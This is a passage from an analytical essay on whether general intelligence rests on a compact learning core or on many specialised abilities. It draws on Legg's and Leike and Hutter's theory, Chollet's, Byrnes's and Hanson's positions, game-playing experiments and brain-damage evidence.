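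*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether the quantities that people need to predict have this structure. Its counterexample is the path of a mass under the gravity of several others. This example is debatable because a simulation can approximate the path for a limited time by calculating the pull between two bodies at a time and adding up the results. Each of these steps has few inputs.

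A more serious difficulty is that sparse structure doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a function from examples. Modern ciphers run quickly, so they have this structure, but their designers make them as hard as possible to predict from past inputs and outputs. Poggio and Gabrieli address the general problem with a second principle, *genericity*. They suppose that the functions we care about contain simple, stable signals that can guide training towards a solution. They call this principle more conjectural than sparse structure.

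Even if both principles are correct, they describe the world and the training process, not the size of the learner. A world built from small reusable parts might equally suit a single general procedure or a large collection of procedures for different parts.

### How complex a general predictor must be

AIXI and Solomonoff induction are not programs, so the question of their size does not arise. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how short a general predictor could be if it had to run on a computer. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and to learn an infinite sequence it only had to stop making mistakes eventually.

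Legg's proof uses a version of Putnam's argument. For any predictor p, consider the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's prediction. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and an instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. Now suppose p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It never learns the reversed sequence, whose complexity must therefore be greater than n:

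n < K(reversed sequence) ≤ K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long.

Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. His predictor consists of a short loop and a very long number, the count of programs up to n bits long that never stop producing output. The loop runs all programs up to that length in parallel until this many have printed enough bits, then ignores the rest because they must have stalled. The number makes up almost all of the predictor's length. It contains nothing recognisable as knowledge of objects, language or physics, and the predictor couldn't work it out by observing the sequence.

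The theorem rules out a short program that eventually learns *every* sequence up to a complexity far above its own length. This includes learners that accumulate knowledge. The theorem already allows the predictor to use everything it has seen, and the program that generates the sequence by reversing each prediction contains a copy of the learner, so it can accumulate the same knowledge.

But the theorem doesn't limit how much a short learner can learn from data. Suppose someone records a million coin tosses and repeats the recording forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition can learn to predict it perfectly once the recording has started again. The program stays short while its memory fills with a million bits from the data. Legg's result therefore allows a short core to build up a large store of knowledge, as long as the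 core doesn't have to succeed on every sequence.

The exceptions may also be irrelevant in practice, because only sequences that take an enormous amount of computation require a long predictor. Legg describes one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps, then follows the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. For the first 100 bits, the limit of 2^n steps is about 10^30, so the predictor can learn practically any sequence that a real computer could generate.

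This short predictor is very slow. After 30 bits, it has to run about 2^31 programs for 2^31 steps each. At a billion steps a second, that takes about 146 years, and each further bit quadruples the time.

Legg also found that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold. For any level above it, the system cannot prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. He concluded that research on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

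### Dependence on the reference machine

All these measures of length depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the bound on the number of prediction errors only by a constant, but the constant can be large. If a machine has no programs shorter than a million bits, the bound is at least a million errors.

For an agent that acts, Leike and Hutter show that there is no limit to how much the choice of reference machine can matter. Their *dogmatic prior* gives very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, such as "do nothing", but yields zero reward forever once it deviates. A suitable reference machine can produce such a prior for any computable policy.

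Suppose AIXI gives a weight of 99% to an imaginary environment in which it stops receiving rewards if it ever acts, and expects an average reward of 0.3 from doing nothing. If it acts, it believes it has a 99% chance of receiving nothing and a 1% chance of receiving at most 1, so it expects no more than 0.01. It therefore does nothing, and experience never corrects the mistake, because the imaginary environment looks the same as a normal one until the agent acts. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

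This leads to strange rankings. An AIXI based on one machine can have almost the lowest possible score when a different machine supplies the weights. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter also describe a version of AIXI that gets only a third of its predictions right in a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would get half right. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. Adding deliberate exploration reduces the problem, but the known method requires the agent to take actions it has good reason to think will reduce its reward or be dangerous.

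An obvious remedy is to choose a natural machine. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested the one with the fewest internal states. Another proposal is to require that programs for either the chosen machine or an agreed machine need only a few extra bits to run on the other. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the agreed machine. They also calculate that if the agent will obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.01, programs for an ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on their dogmatic one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still described the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial".

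The same problem affects claims about a compact core. If a computer had a complete general learner built in, a single instruction could start it. The learner's program would be very short, but only because the computer already contained the rest. A claim that the core is a short program is therefore informative only if we choose the machine before looking for the program. Ordinary programming languages are a reasonable choice, since nobody designed them with a general learner built in.

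Sterkenburg applies a similar argument to the idea that AI research is gradually approximating Solomonoff induction. For any predictor that runs on a computer, one can choose a reference machine and limits on time and program length that make it count as an approximation, so describing a neural network as one does little to explain why it works. He argues that it is more useful to ask what a particular learner assumes and what kind of data those assumptions suit.

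### Bennett's argument for weak hypotheses

In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the idea that short hypotheses generalise because they are short. He argues that simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form, while generalisation depends on what the hypothesis does. Any hypothesis can have an equally simple form in a suitable language. He proposes that a learner should instead choose the *weakest* hypothesis that works, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities.

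Suppose three balls land 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres from a post. "Balls land 1.2 to 1.4 metres away" and "balls land 1.0 to 2.0 metres away" are the same length and both fit the data. The second is weaker because it allows more outcomes, and it will still be true if the next ball lands at 1.5 metres. "Balls land somewhere" is weaker still but too vague to help someone catch a ball, so the preference for weaker hypotheses applies only among those specific enough for the task.

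Bennett presents a proof that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises generalisation. In his experiments, this preference generalised at 110 to 500% of the rate achieved by a preference for simple forms. He argues that simplicity and generalisation go together in practice, but that simplicity isn't the cause. A finite physical system can hold only limited information, so it can use only some of the possible forms. Processes that favour generalisation, such as natural selection, will then tend to give weak hypotheses simple forms.

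Bennett's proof is still subject to the no-free-lunch theorem. Weak hypotheses can't do better on new cases when all labellings count equally, so the result must depend on assumptions about which tasks occur or how to count possibilities. The argument also concerns the size of the *hypotheses*, not the size of the *learner*. A short program could search for the weakest hypothesis just as it could search for the shortest.

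The reception Bennett reports is favourable but limited. His university accepted the thesis without corrections, and he quotes an anonymous examiner who called it "a foundational advance" in understanding inductive bias. He published the central results at a specialist conference on artificial general intelligence and at IJCAI, a large general AI conference. A related paper won an award at the former in 2024. Reviewers and examiners can judge whether an argument is sound and original, but they don't usually repeat the experiments. The reported advantage would be more convincing if independent groups found it on tasks they chose themselves.

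### When computing time is limited

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin might replace it in tests of intelligence. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that print x

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's score. A 200-bit program that takes 2^100 steps scores 300, while a 250-bit program that produces the same output in 2^20 steps scores 270, so the longer program counts as simpler. Storing knowledge in a program can therefore lower its score, even though it makes the program longer, if it saves enough searching.

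Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include time. A sequence that reverses each of a predictor's predictions takes hardly longer to generate than the predictions themselves. So if a predictor uses a second of computing for each bit, a similar computer can generate this sequence at about one bit a second. This is true of every predictor, whether a small core or an enormous collection of specialised parts.

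A time limit also removes most of the advantage of Legg's short, slow predictor. Suppose a predictor may take at most 2^40 steps per bit, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. A sequence's complexity here is the length in bits of a program that generates it, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps that program needs per bit. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million, the predictor must itself have a complexity of about a million, measured the same way. Its running time can contribute at most 40 to that total, so its program must be about 999,960 bits long.

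This result also covers *every* sequence up to a certain complexity, including those built by reversing the learner's own predictions. A short, fast learner could still succeed on the much smaller range of problems that people and machines encounter. Legg thought that progress would probably require restricting both the predictor and the source of the data, and considering how quickly the predictor learns. He expected this to be a much harder problem and did not solve it.

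For the existence claim, theory thus provides a short program that learns almost anything a real computer could generate, but only if there is no limit on computing time. Theory has neither produced nor ruled out a short program that learns quickly on the problems that occur in practice. For the generalisation claim, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that training examples alone can't determine the right answers elsewhere, so a learner also needs some inductive bias. That bias could be a compact preference for certain kinds of rule, a long list of assumptions left by evolution, or something acquired from earlier training on other data.

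## The case that general intelligence has a small core

Theory doesn't rule out a short program that learns quickly on the problems people face, and several researchers expect someone to write one. They describe it differently and don't all mean the same thing by "small". Most start from the observation that people with much the same brain have learned to farm, do algebra and fly helicopters, although evolution prepared them for none of these.

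### Chollet: few abstractions, many combinations

Chollet thinks the situations people meet look endlessly new but consist of a small number of structures in different arrangements. He calls this the *kaleidoscope hypothesis*, because a kaleidoscope's mirrors turn a few pieces of coloured glass into endless patterns. In his view, an intelligent system extracts the structures, or abstractions, from its experience and recombines them when something new comes up.

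François Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. One depends on measurable similarity, as when someone recognises a friend's face in poor light. The other depends on shared structure beneath different appearances, as when a bakery queue and a list of documents waiting for a printer both follow the rule "first come, first served". Chollet thinks that intelligence needs both kinds, and that deep learning is good at the first but often fails at the second.

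*How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, a Y Combinator podcast interview from March 2026, has a chapter titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an AI-generated summary of the interview, Chollet answered that true AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base. At 40 characters a line, 10,000 lines of code would take up about 400 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs.

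This claim limits the length of the program but not the size of the knowledge base. It also doesn't distinguish Chollet's position from its rivals, since the code that trains a large language model can be even shorter. The difference has to be in what the code can do, and Chollet expects his code to learn from far less data.

### How Ndea's design is meant to work

Chollet's research lab, Ndea, works on *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples. The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. If a solution consists of six operations in the right order, and there are 50 operations to choose from, there are 50⁶ possible programs, or about 15.6 billion.

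The design that The Decoder describes reduces this number in two ways. First, a neural network suggests promising operations for each problem. If it narrows the choice to five at each step, only 5⁶ = 15,625 programs remain. Second, the system keeps a library of abstractions from earlier problems and adds to it as it solves more. If the library already has one operation that does the first three steps and another that does the last three, the solution is only two operations long. With 52 operations available, that leaves 52² = 2,704 candidates, even without the network.

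The network may rule out an operation that the solution needs. The library helps only if new problems share parts with old ones, so the design depends on the kaleidoscope hypothesis being true.

By 2026 Ndea's stated aim was to rebuild machine learning on a different foundation. Deep learning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a network's weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces its errors. A program has no such direction, because changing one symbol can change everything it does. Summify reports that Ndea is developing a substitute called "symbolic descent", which looks for the shortest symbolic model of the data. The underlying principle is *minimum description length*, which selects the model H that minimises

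L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the model and L(D | H) is the length of whatever must be added to recover the data D. Suppose there are 1,000 observations of 10 bits each, so that storing them all takes 10,000 bits. A 200-bit rule gets 950 of them right, and each of the 50 exceptions costs 20 bits, ten to say which observation it is and ten to correct it. The total is 1,200 bits. A 900-bit rule with no exceptions is therefore better, although the rule itself is longer.

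Bennett's objection, that being short is not what makes a hypothesis generalise, also applies to this principle. According to Summify, Chollet himself puts the approach's chance of success at about 10 to 15%.

### Yudkowsky and Ruthenis: an ability that works in any domain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*. Optimisation means steering events towards preferred outcomes that would be unlikely by chance. He measures it in bits:

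optimisation = −log₂(share of possible outcomes that are at least as good)

Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes takes 10 bits of optimisation. "Efficient" means the system does this with little time, computing or material. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A person can study hives and dams and learn to build either.

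Yudkowsky argues for generality from human evolution. None of our ancestors had more children because they could do calculus or design a rocket, yet natural selection, which rewarded success at a limited range of tasks, produced a mind that could do science. This shows that human abilities reach well beyond the tasks that shaped them, but not that one small mechanism is responsible, because a collection of older abilities might also combine to serve new purposes. Yudkowsky once wrote that intelligence expresses a complex set of principles, so his definition is compatible with a large and intricate mind.

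Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, proposes a more specific mechanism. He thinks a general mind needs a way to represent anything, including abstract objects, and a planning procedure that can immediately use whatever the mind represents. In his view, an animal learns what a new fruit is and whether it is good by eating it, while a person can hear the rules of a game and work out good moves before playing.

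Ruthenis gives the example of someone who has completely forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think. He expects this person to beat an opponent who moves at random. From the rules alone, the person can work out, for instance, that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two.

Ruthenis suspects that a mind either has this ability or lacks it. But he thinks the procedure is useful only with a complicated model of the world and many learned shortcuts, so his core is a small part of a large mind. A critic replied that computers have long combined general-purpose representations with planning, and that this alone brought no great improvement. The critic thinks people surpass other animals because language and culture let them accumulate better concepts. Ruthenis answered that only a mind that already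 has the general procedure can have language and culture. Neither had an experiment that could decide between these explanations.

### Byrnes: one learning algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he identifies with the learning algorithm of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He believes this algorithm starts from random connections and is more or less the same throughout the cortex.

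Byrnes's main evidence is human versatility. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and with it a person can learn industrial design or improve within hours at remotely controlling an unfamiliar robot. Neither job requires a new kind of brain, and he expects that a future AI design will likewise be able to learn new jobs without being redesigned.

He bases unusually strong predictions on this. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. He also expects that once the new approach shows clear promise, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, a system that far surpasses people in essentially every domain.

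A critic of the essay accepts that a simple core may exist but doubts that people would find a good version of it quickly. The critic says that early versions would probably need far more computing power, and that simple ideas can take years to develop. Byrnes agrees that finding the core could be hard, and compares it to a mathematical proof that looks elegant only after someone has found it. He also says nobody knows how the cortex works, so his belief that its algorithm is simple rests on indirect evidence.

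### The genome, the cortex and the ferrets

Some of that evidence comes from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording even one bit about each would take more than 16,000 times the capacity of the genome, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. The genome can't contain a wiring diagram that encodes what an adult knows, so most of the detail must come from growth and learning.

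But six billion bits is nearly 1,900 times the length of a 10,000-line program. A genome could specify a thousand separate mechanisms of a million bits each using only a sixth of its capacity. The argument rules out innate knowledge on the scale of everything an adult knows, but not a large collection of innate abilities.

The main reply to the biological arguments is that evolution supplies strong priors. Genes can encode these priors without listing individual connections, because a few rules of growth can produce an elaborate circuit. Spiders build webs without being taught, and foals walk within hours of birth. On this view, people learn quickly because evolution has already built much of what they need into the brain, and a developer who copied only the learning algorithm would get a much slower learner.

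The uniformity of the cortex is more direct evidence for a single algorithm. Byrnes describes about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of one learning algorithm to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered this common architecture, and contrasts it with the view that the brain is a jumble of evolved mechanisms. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's version, in which the learning part of the brain produces little of use at birth and gradually finds patterns in the world. A separate steering part does not learn in this way. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes places the steering part in the brainstem and hypothalamus, and says he isn't sure how mainstream his hypothesis is.

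Anatomists divide the cortex into dozens of areas by how their cells are arranged, and one of the usual layers is barely visible in the area that controls movement. These differences could be minor variations in one algorithm or signs of different algorithms. Other mammals also have a layered cortex, so a common algorithm can't by itself explain why people do physics and mice don't. Defenders of a small core need to add something to the explanation, such as a larger brain, language or a stronger interest in ideas.

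Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested whether the function of a region of cortex is fixed in advance. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries signals from the ears. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. This is strong evidence that input helps determine what a region of cortex does, and that regions for different senses can learn in similar ways.

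The rewired cortex did not work as well as normal visual cortex, which suggests that some of the usual specialisation is innate. The result also concerns the senses, so it doesn't show that the algorithm that lets auditory cortex learn to see can plan a journey or prove a theorem. Damage to a specialised brain area causes specific losses whether the specialisation is innate or learned.

### What happens when a game stops looking familiar

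If people learn new tasks quickly because of a general mechanism, they should still do well when their earlier knowledge doesn't help much. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much that knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. They then changed its appearance or controls while keeping the underlying structure and shortest solution the same.

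A different group of 120 people played each version. They were told to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but were told nothing about the goal.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
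| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is textured, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the plain-block objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the visual cues missing, players moved almost at random. Many quit, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute figure may describe unusually persistent players.

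To check whether the changed versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent performed about as well when they disguised the objects, added decoys or filled the empty space. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network tends by design to treat similar images alike. People therefore seem to have slowed down mostly because they could no longer use what they already knew.

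The most general knowledge helped players most. Their performance fell more when they lost the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating than when they couldn't recognise a key. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these ideas in roughly the order of their importance in the game. These findings are suggestive, but they cover only a few kinds of knowledge in one game and don't show which are innate.

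Familiar cues can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What defenders can answer

People still had a large advantage over the agent after losing some of the cues. In a preliminary experiment with the smaller game, players needed about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The agent needed about four million in both cases, roughly 600 times as many as people needed with the unfamiliar textures. However, the players still had their knowledge of gravity, arrow keys and what games are like, and the agent used an algorithm from 2017, so the experiment can't show that a core explains the gap.

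Defenders can also say that the missing cues were part of the knowledge base, not the core. Byrnes thinks general intelligence is the ability to work things out, not the knowledge someone already has. He thinks the players learned about ladders and keys earlier in their lives, using the same learning algorithm. Chollet's 10,000 lines of code would also draw on a large store of knowledge.

This answer is compatible with a compact core existing, but it weakens the claim that the core determines how AI generalises. If the mechanism stays the same while the time to solve an unfamiliar game rises from 1.8 to 20 minutes, the relevant knowledge must account for much of the difference.

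### What the position predicts

The clearest prediction is that a system with the core should improve quickly in a new field, even if its training never covered that field. It might know nothing about the field at first, so it could fail a test that gives it no chance to learn. Byrnes expects that an advanced AI that had never encountered cryptocurrency would spend a day studying the subject and become better than the world's experts.

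Chollet's version also predicts that a system will generalise well to problems that combine abstractions it already has, and will need more experience for problems that require a new one. Ruthenis's version predicts a sudden improvement across many domains when a system acquires the general procedure, whereas a system that accumulated separate skills would improve in one area after another.

Chollet, Byrnes and Ruthenis all doubt that language models have the core, although Chollet's assessment has changed. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes a 2024 talk in which he argued that apparent progress on some of the models' weaknesses came from superficial fixes. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on his ARC puzzles, he wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems (quoted on Willison's weblog). According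 to Summify, in 2026 he credited the success of AI coding agents mainly to computers being able to check code automatically, and didn't think it necessarily showed greater fluid intelligence.

Ruthenis has said that language models only appear to communicate and are really producing reflexes. Byrnes thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, which he expects to limit them to roughly what people already know. He defended this view again in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). According to one reader's summary, he argues there that an imitator gets information from every word of text, while reinforcement learning needs far more text to teach anything new. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly make a model better at choosing when to use forms of reasoning it has already copied.

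Byrnes contrasts language models with the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language without growing up with one. He says a language model trained on text with no grammar would not invent any. But the children could communicate with each other, and they may have had an innate disposition towards grammar, so the example is at least as good evidence for evolved priors as for a general learner.

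The critic of *Foom & Doom 1* disagrees with it about which systems lack simplicity. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, and that the brain looks far more complex. If he is right, people have already built general-purpose systems around a simple learning procedure, and we can infer little from the procedure's simplicity about how much data it needs.

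## The case that it is a collection of specialised abilities

A simple learning procedure may still produce a large collection of narrow skills. Several researchers think general intelligence is such a collection, with no single mechanism behind it.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave this view its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as a society of small processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. For example, when a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another releases it at the top, while a higher-level agent only switches these on in the right order. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of the agents and the connections between them, not from any one principle.

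### Pinker: better gadgets, not a wonder algorithm

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that goals have to come from outside the system and that no physical system can know every law of the world around it, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expects a series of better gadgets rather than a "wonder algorithm", and doubts that anyone would care whether the best automated driver was also a good babysitter.

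Different goals don't always need different mechanisms, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Pinker notes that a basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. But a coach who understands the game could use the same knowledge and reasoning to plan for either result.

Aaronson replied that he could not define superintelligence but could describe a clear case of it, a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster. He said that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker answered that raw speed achieves little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets an exhaustive search reach theories only about ten bits longer. Aaronson pointed out that the simulation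 would already have Einstein's talent for finding short cuts. He is right, but the example doesn't help to decide whether intelligence has a core, because the simulation would be just as impressive if Einstein's brain consisted of ten thousand specialised parts.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who sees no reason to bundle conversation, music, record-keeping and difficult calculations into one device. Computers turned out to do all of these with the same kind of processor, but the processor needs different software for each job.

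Pinker gave self-driving cars as an example, arguing that progress on them had come from engineering aimed at that problem, not from an AI with a high IQ. He also said in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3, then a leading language model, to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. People now use general-purpose language models for both, so the forecast that AI would come as separate gadgets has held up poorly for written work. He could still be right about the mechanism, since one network might contain many specialised circuits.

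### Hanson: most of the ability is in the content

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2011 on whether the first group to build a self-improving AI would quickly come to control much of the world. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the key issue is how powerful undiscovered insights about thinking *in general* are compared with knowledge of particular topics. He believes these insights are minor. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but thinks their abilities will come mainly from "vast mental content" and computing power.

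In studies of innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and improvements with a very wide scope are rare. Intelligence covers practically all mental tasks, so an insight that improved all of it would be exceptional. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that academics like to reduce things to a simple essence, while organisms and industries advance through many small changes. He expects intelligence to resemble organisms and industries, with most of its value in tools that are not fully general.

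If a system works in 1,000 equally important areas, an insight that improves its general method of thinking by 10% improves its average performance by 10%. An insight that improves its work in one area by 10% raises the average by only 0.01%, so a small team would need a thousand such insights to achieve the same result.

Yudkowsky cited the difference in ability between people and chimpanzees, whose brains are broadly similar, as evidence for powerful general insights. Hanson, like Ruthenis's critic, attributes the difference to language and culture. He adds that culture brings little benefit until a species can pass on discoveries well enough for knowledge to accumulate. On this account, modest changes to the brain had enormous effects, and most of a modern person's ability comes from what other people discovered.

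Hanson also cites Doug Lenat, who wrote an early self-modifying program called Eurisko. Working on it led Lenat to conclude that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, so he started Cyc, a huge store of hand-written knowledge. Hanson admitted in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast. Language models later confirmed part of his view, because they needed huge amounts of content and computing power. But they acquired the content through one general training method, which counts against the view that each area needs its own method.

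### What a gain in one area should do elsewhere

The disagreement becomes easier to test when each side states what it expects to carry over from one domain to another.

The *compact hypothesis* is that a single process can solve problems efficiently in all the domains that matter in the real world. The *ensemble hypothesis* is that any single process is either too slow or too narrow, so a general system has to combine many specialised problem-solvers. A third possibility is that a general process builds specialised ones as it needs them. A person who takes up chess would then use general machinery to develop chess-specific machinery, and use that to play.

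| Hypothesis | Improving at one task | Starting in a new domain | Improving the general machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Helps in other domains | Good results with little extra learning | Raises performance everywhere |
| Ensemble | Helps only in closely related domains | Poor results unless an existing part fits | Has little effect, because there is little of it |
| General builder | Helps only in closely related domains | Poor at first, then better with practice | Makes new learning faster but leaves existing skills as they are |

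A real mind could lie somewhere between these extremes. Even a mind with a single process would store some knowledge that is useful for only one task, such as chess openings.

Many defenders of a small core are describing a general mechanism for building skills. Byrnes identifies the core with a learning algorithm, and Chollet's short program relies on a library of abstractions that it has to acquire. Both can accept that an adult mind is full of specialised skills, but they need to deny that each skill requires its own way of learning.

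### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues favour an adaptable system over human-like generality. They call this system *superhuman adaptable intelligence* and define it as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and able to adapt to "tasks outside the human domain that have utility".

Goldfeder and colleagues first argue for specialisation on the grounds that resources are limited, so a system that spreads its capacity over many tasks has less for each. Training on one task can also damage performance on another if the two need conflicting changes to the same weights. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each input to a specialised subset of their weights. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, became so accurate through training and design choices aimed at that one problem. The researchers doubt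 that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialised system at either task, unless it contained specialised components.

These arguments concern finished skills. For acquiring skills, the paper recommends *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, for example by predicting missing parts. According to the paper, this should supply generic knowledge that a system can then build on to specialise. The paper argues against one best architecture, but its proposal is closer to a general builder than to Pinker's gadgets.

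LeCun put the argument more bluntly on a podcast in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the generality of human intelligence is an illusion, and that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he says a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains come close to this. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

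Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite. That is true of every finite system, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn, so it is a poor reason to call people specialists. Hassabis's theoretical point is no better, because an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable if it has enough time and memory. The important question is how efficiently a system learns the structured problems it actually meets, and neither argument is about that.

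The chess example doesn't help LeCun much either. If people play badly because they lack memory, a fully general learner with the same memory would play badly too. Fast Company (2025) reports a simpler objection from other researchers, that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a machine such as a calculator.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about existing systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both said separately at Davos in January that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

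### When brain damage removes one ability

Brain injuries often impair some abilities much more than others. If a single mechanism did all our thinking, damage to it should affect everything. People with *prosopagnosia* have great difficulty recognising faces, and *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* cites several patients who acquired it but could still recognise other kinds of object.

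A patient called CK acquired the opposite problem to prosopagnosia and could identify faces but had significant difficulty with everyday objects. This is evidence that faces are not just difficult objects. Faces all share the same basic features, so they might be harder to tell apart than chairs or cups, and mild damage to a general recognition system would then affect them first. But that can't explain why CK had trouble with the easier objects and could still identify faces. Busigny and Rossion (2010) also reject a version of this explanation in *Acquired Prosopagnosia Is Not due to a General Impairment in Fine-Grained Recognition*.

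It is less certain how cleanly face and object recognition separate. Whether prosopagnosia also affects the recognition of other objects to some degree is still listed as an open issue in *Progress in perceptual research* (Albonico and Barton, 2019). The condition can also develop without brain injury, and results for this form have differed between samples. Christian Gerlach and Randi Starrfelt first studied ten people with this form and found that they had trouble recognising objects as well as faces. The researchers then repeated the work with 21 others, whose object recognition was within the normal range (*Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024).

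Reading is a more revealing case because it has to be learned. In *pure alexia*, a brain injury impairs the recognition of written words but spares the recognition of faces. Some critics say that tests of the spared ability were not sensitive enough to detect milder problems, but *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) defends the view that people can lose either ability without the other. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so evolution has had no time to produce a specialised mechanism for reading, and every reader's brain must have developed one through learning.

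Even face recognition depends partly on experience. At six months, infants tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Selective brain damage is good evidence that an adult mind has specialised parts, which counts against the compact hypothesis as an account of how people perceive. But because experience can help shape those parts, the damage doesn't show whether one process or many built them.

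### Chess lessons, music lessons and memory training

Psychologists call it *far transfer* when practice at one skill improves a very different one, for example if chess lessons improve a child's mathematics. Chess masters and expert musicians are on average more intelligent than other people. This may be because of far transfer, or because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess or music and to do well at them.

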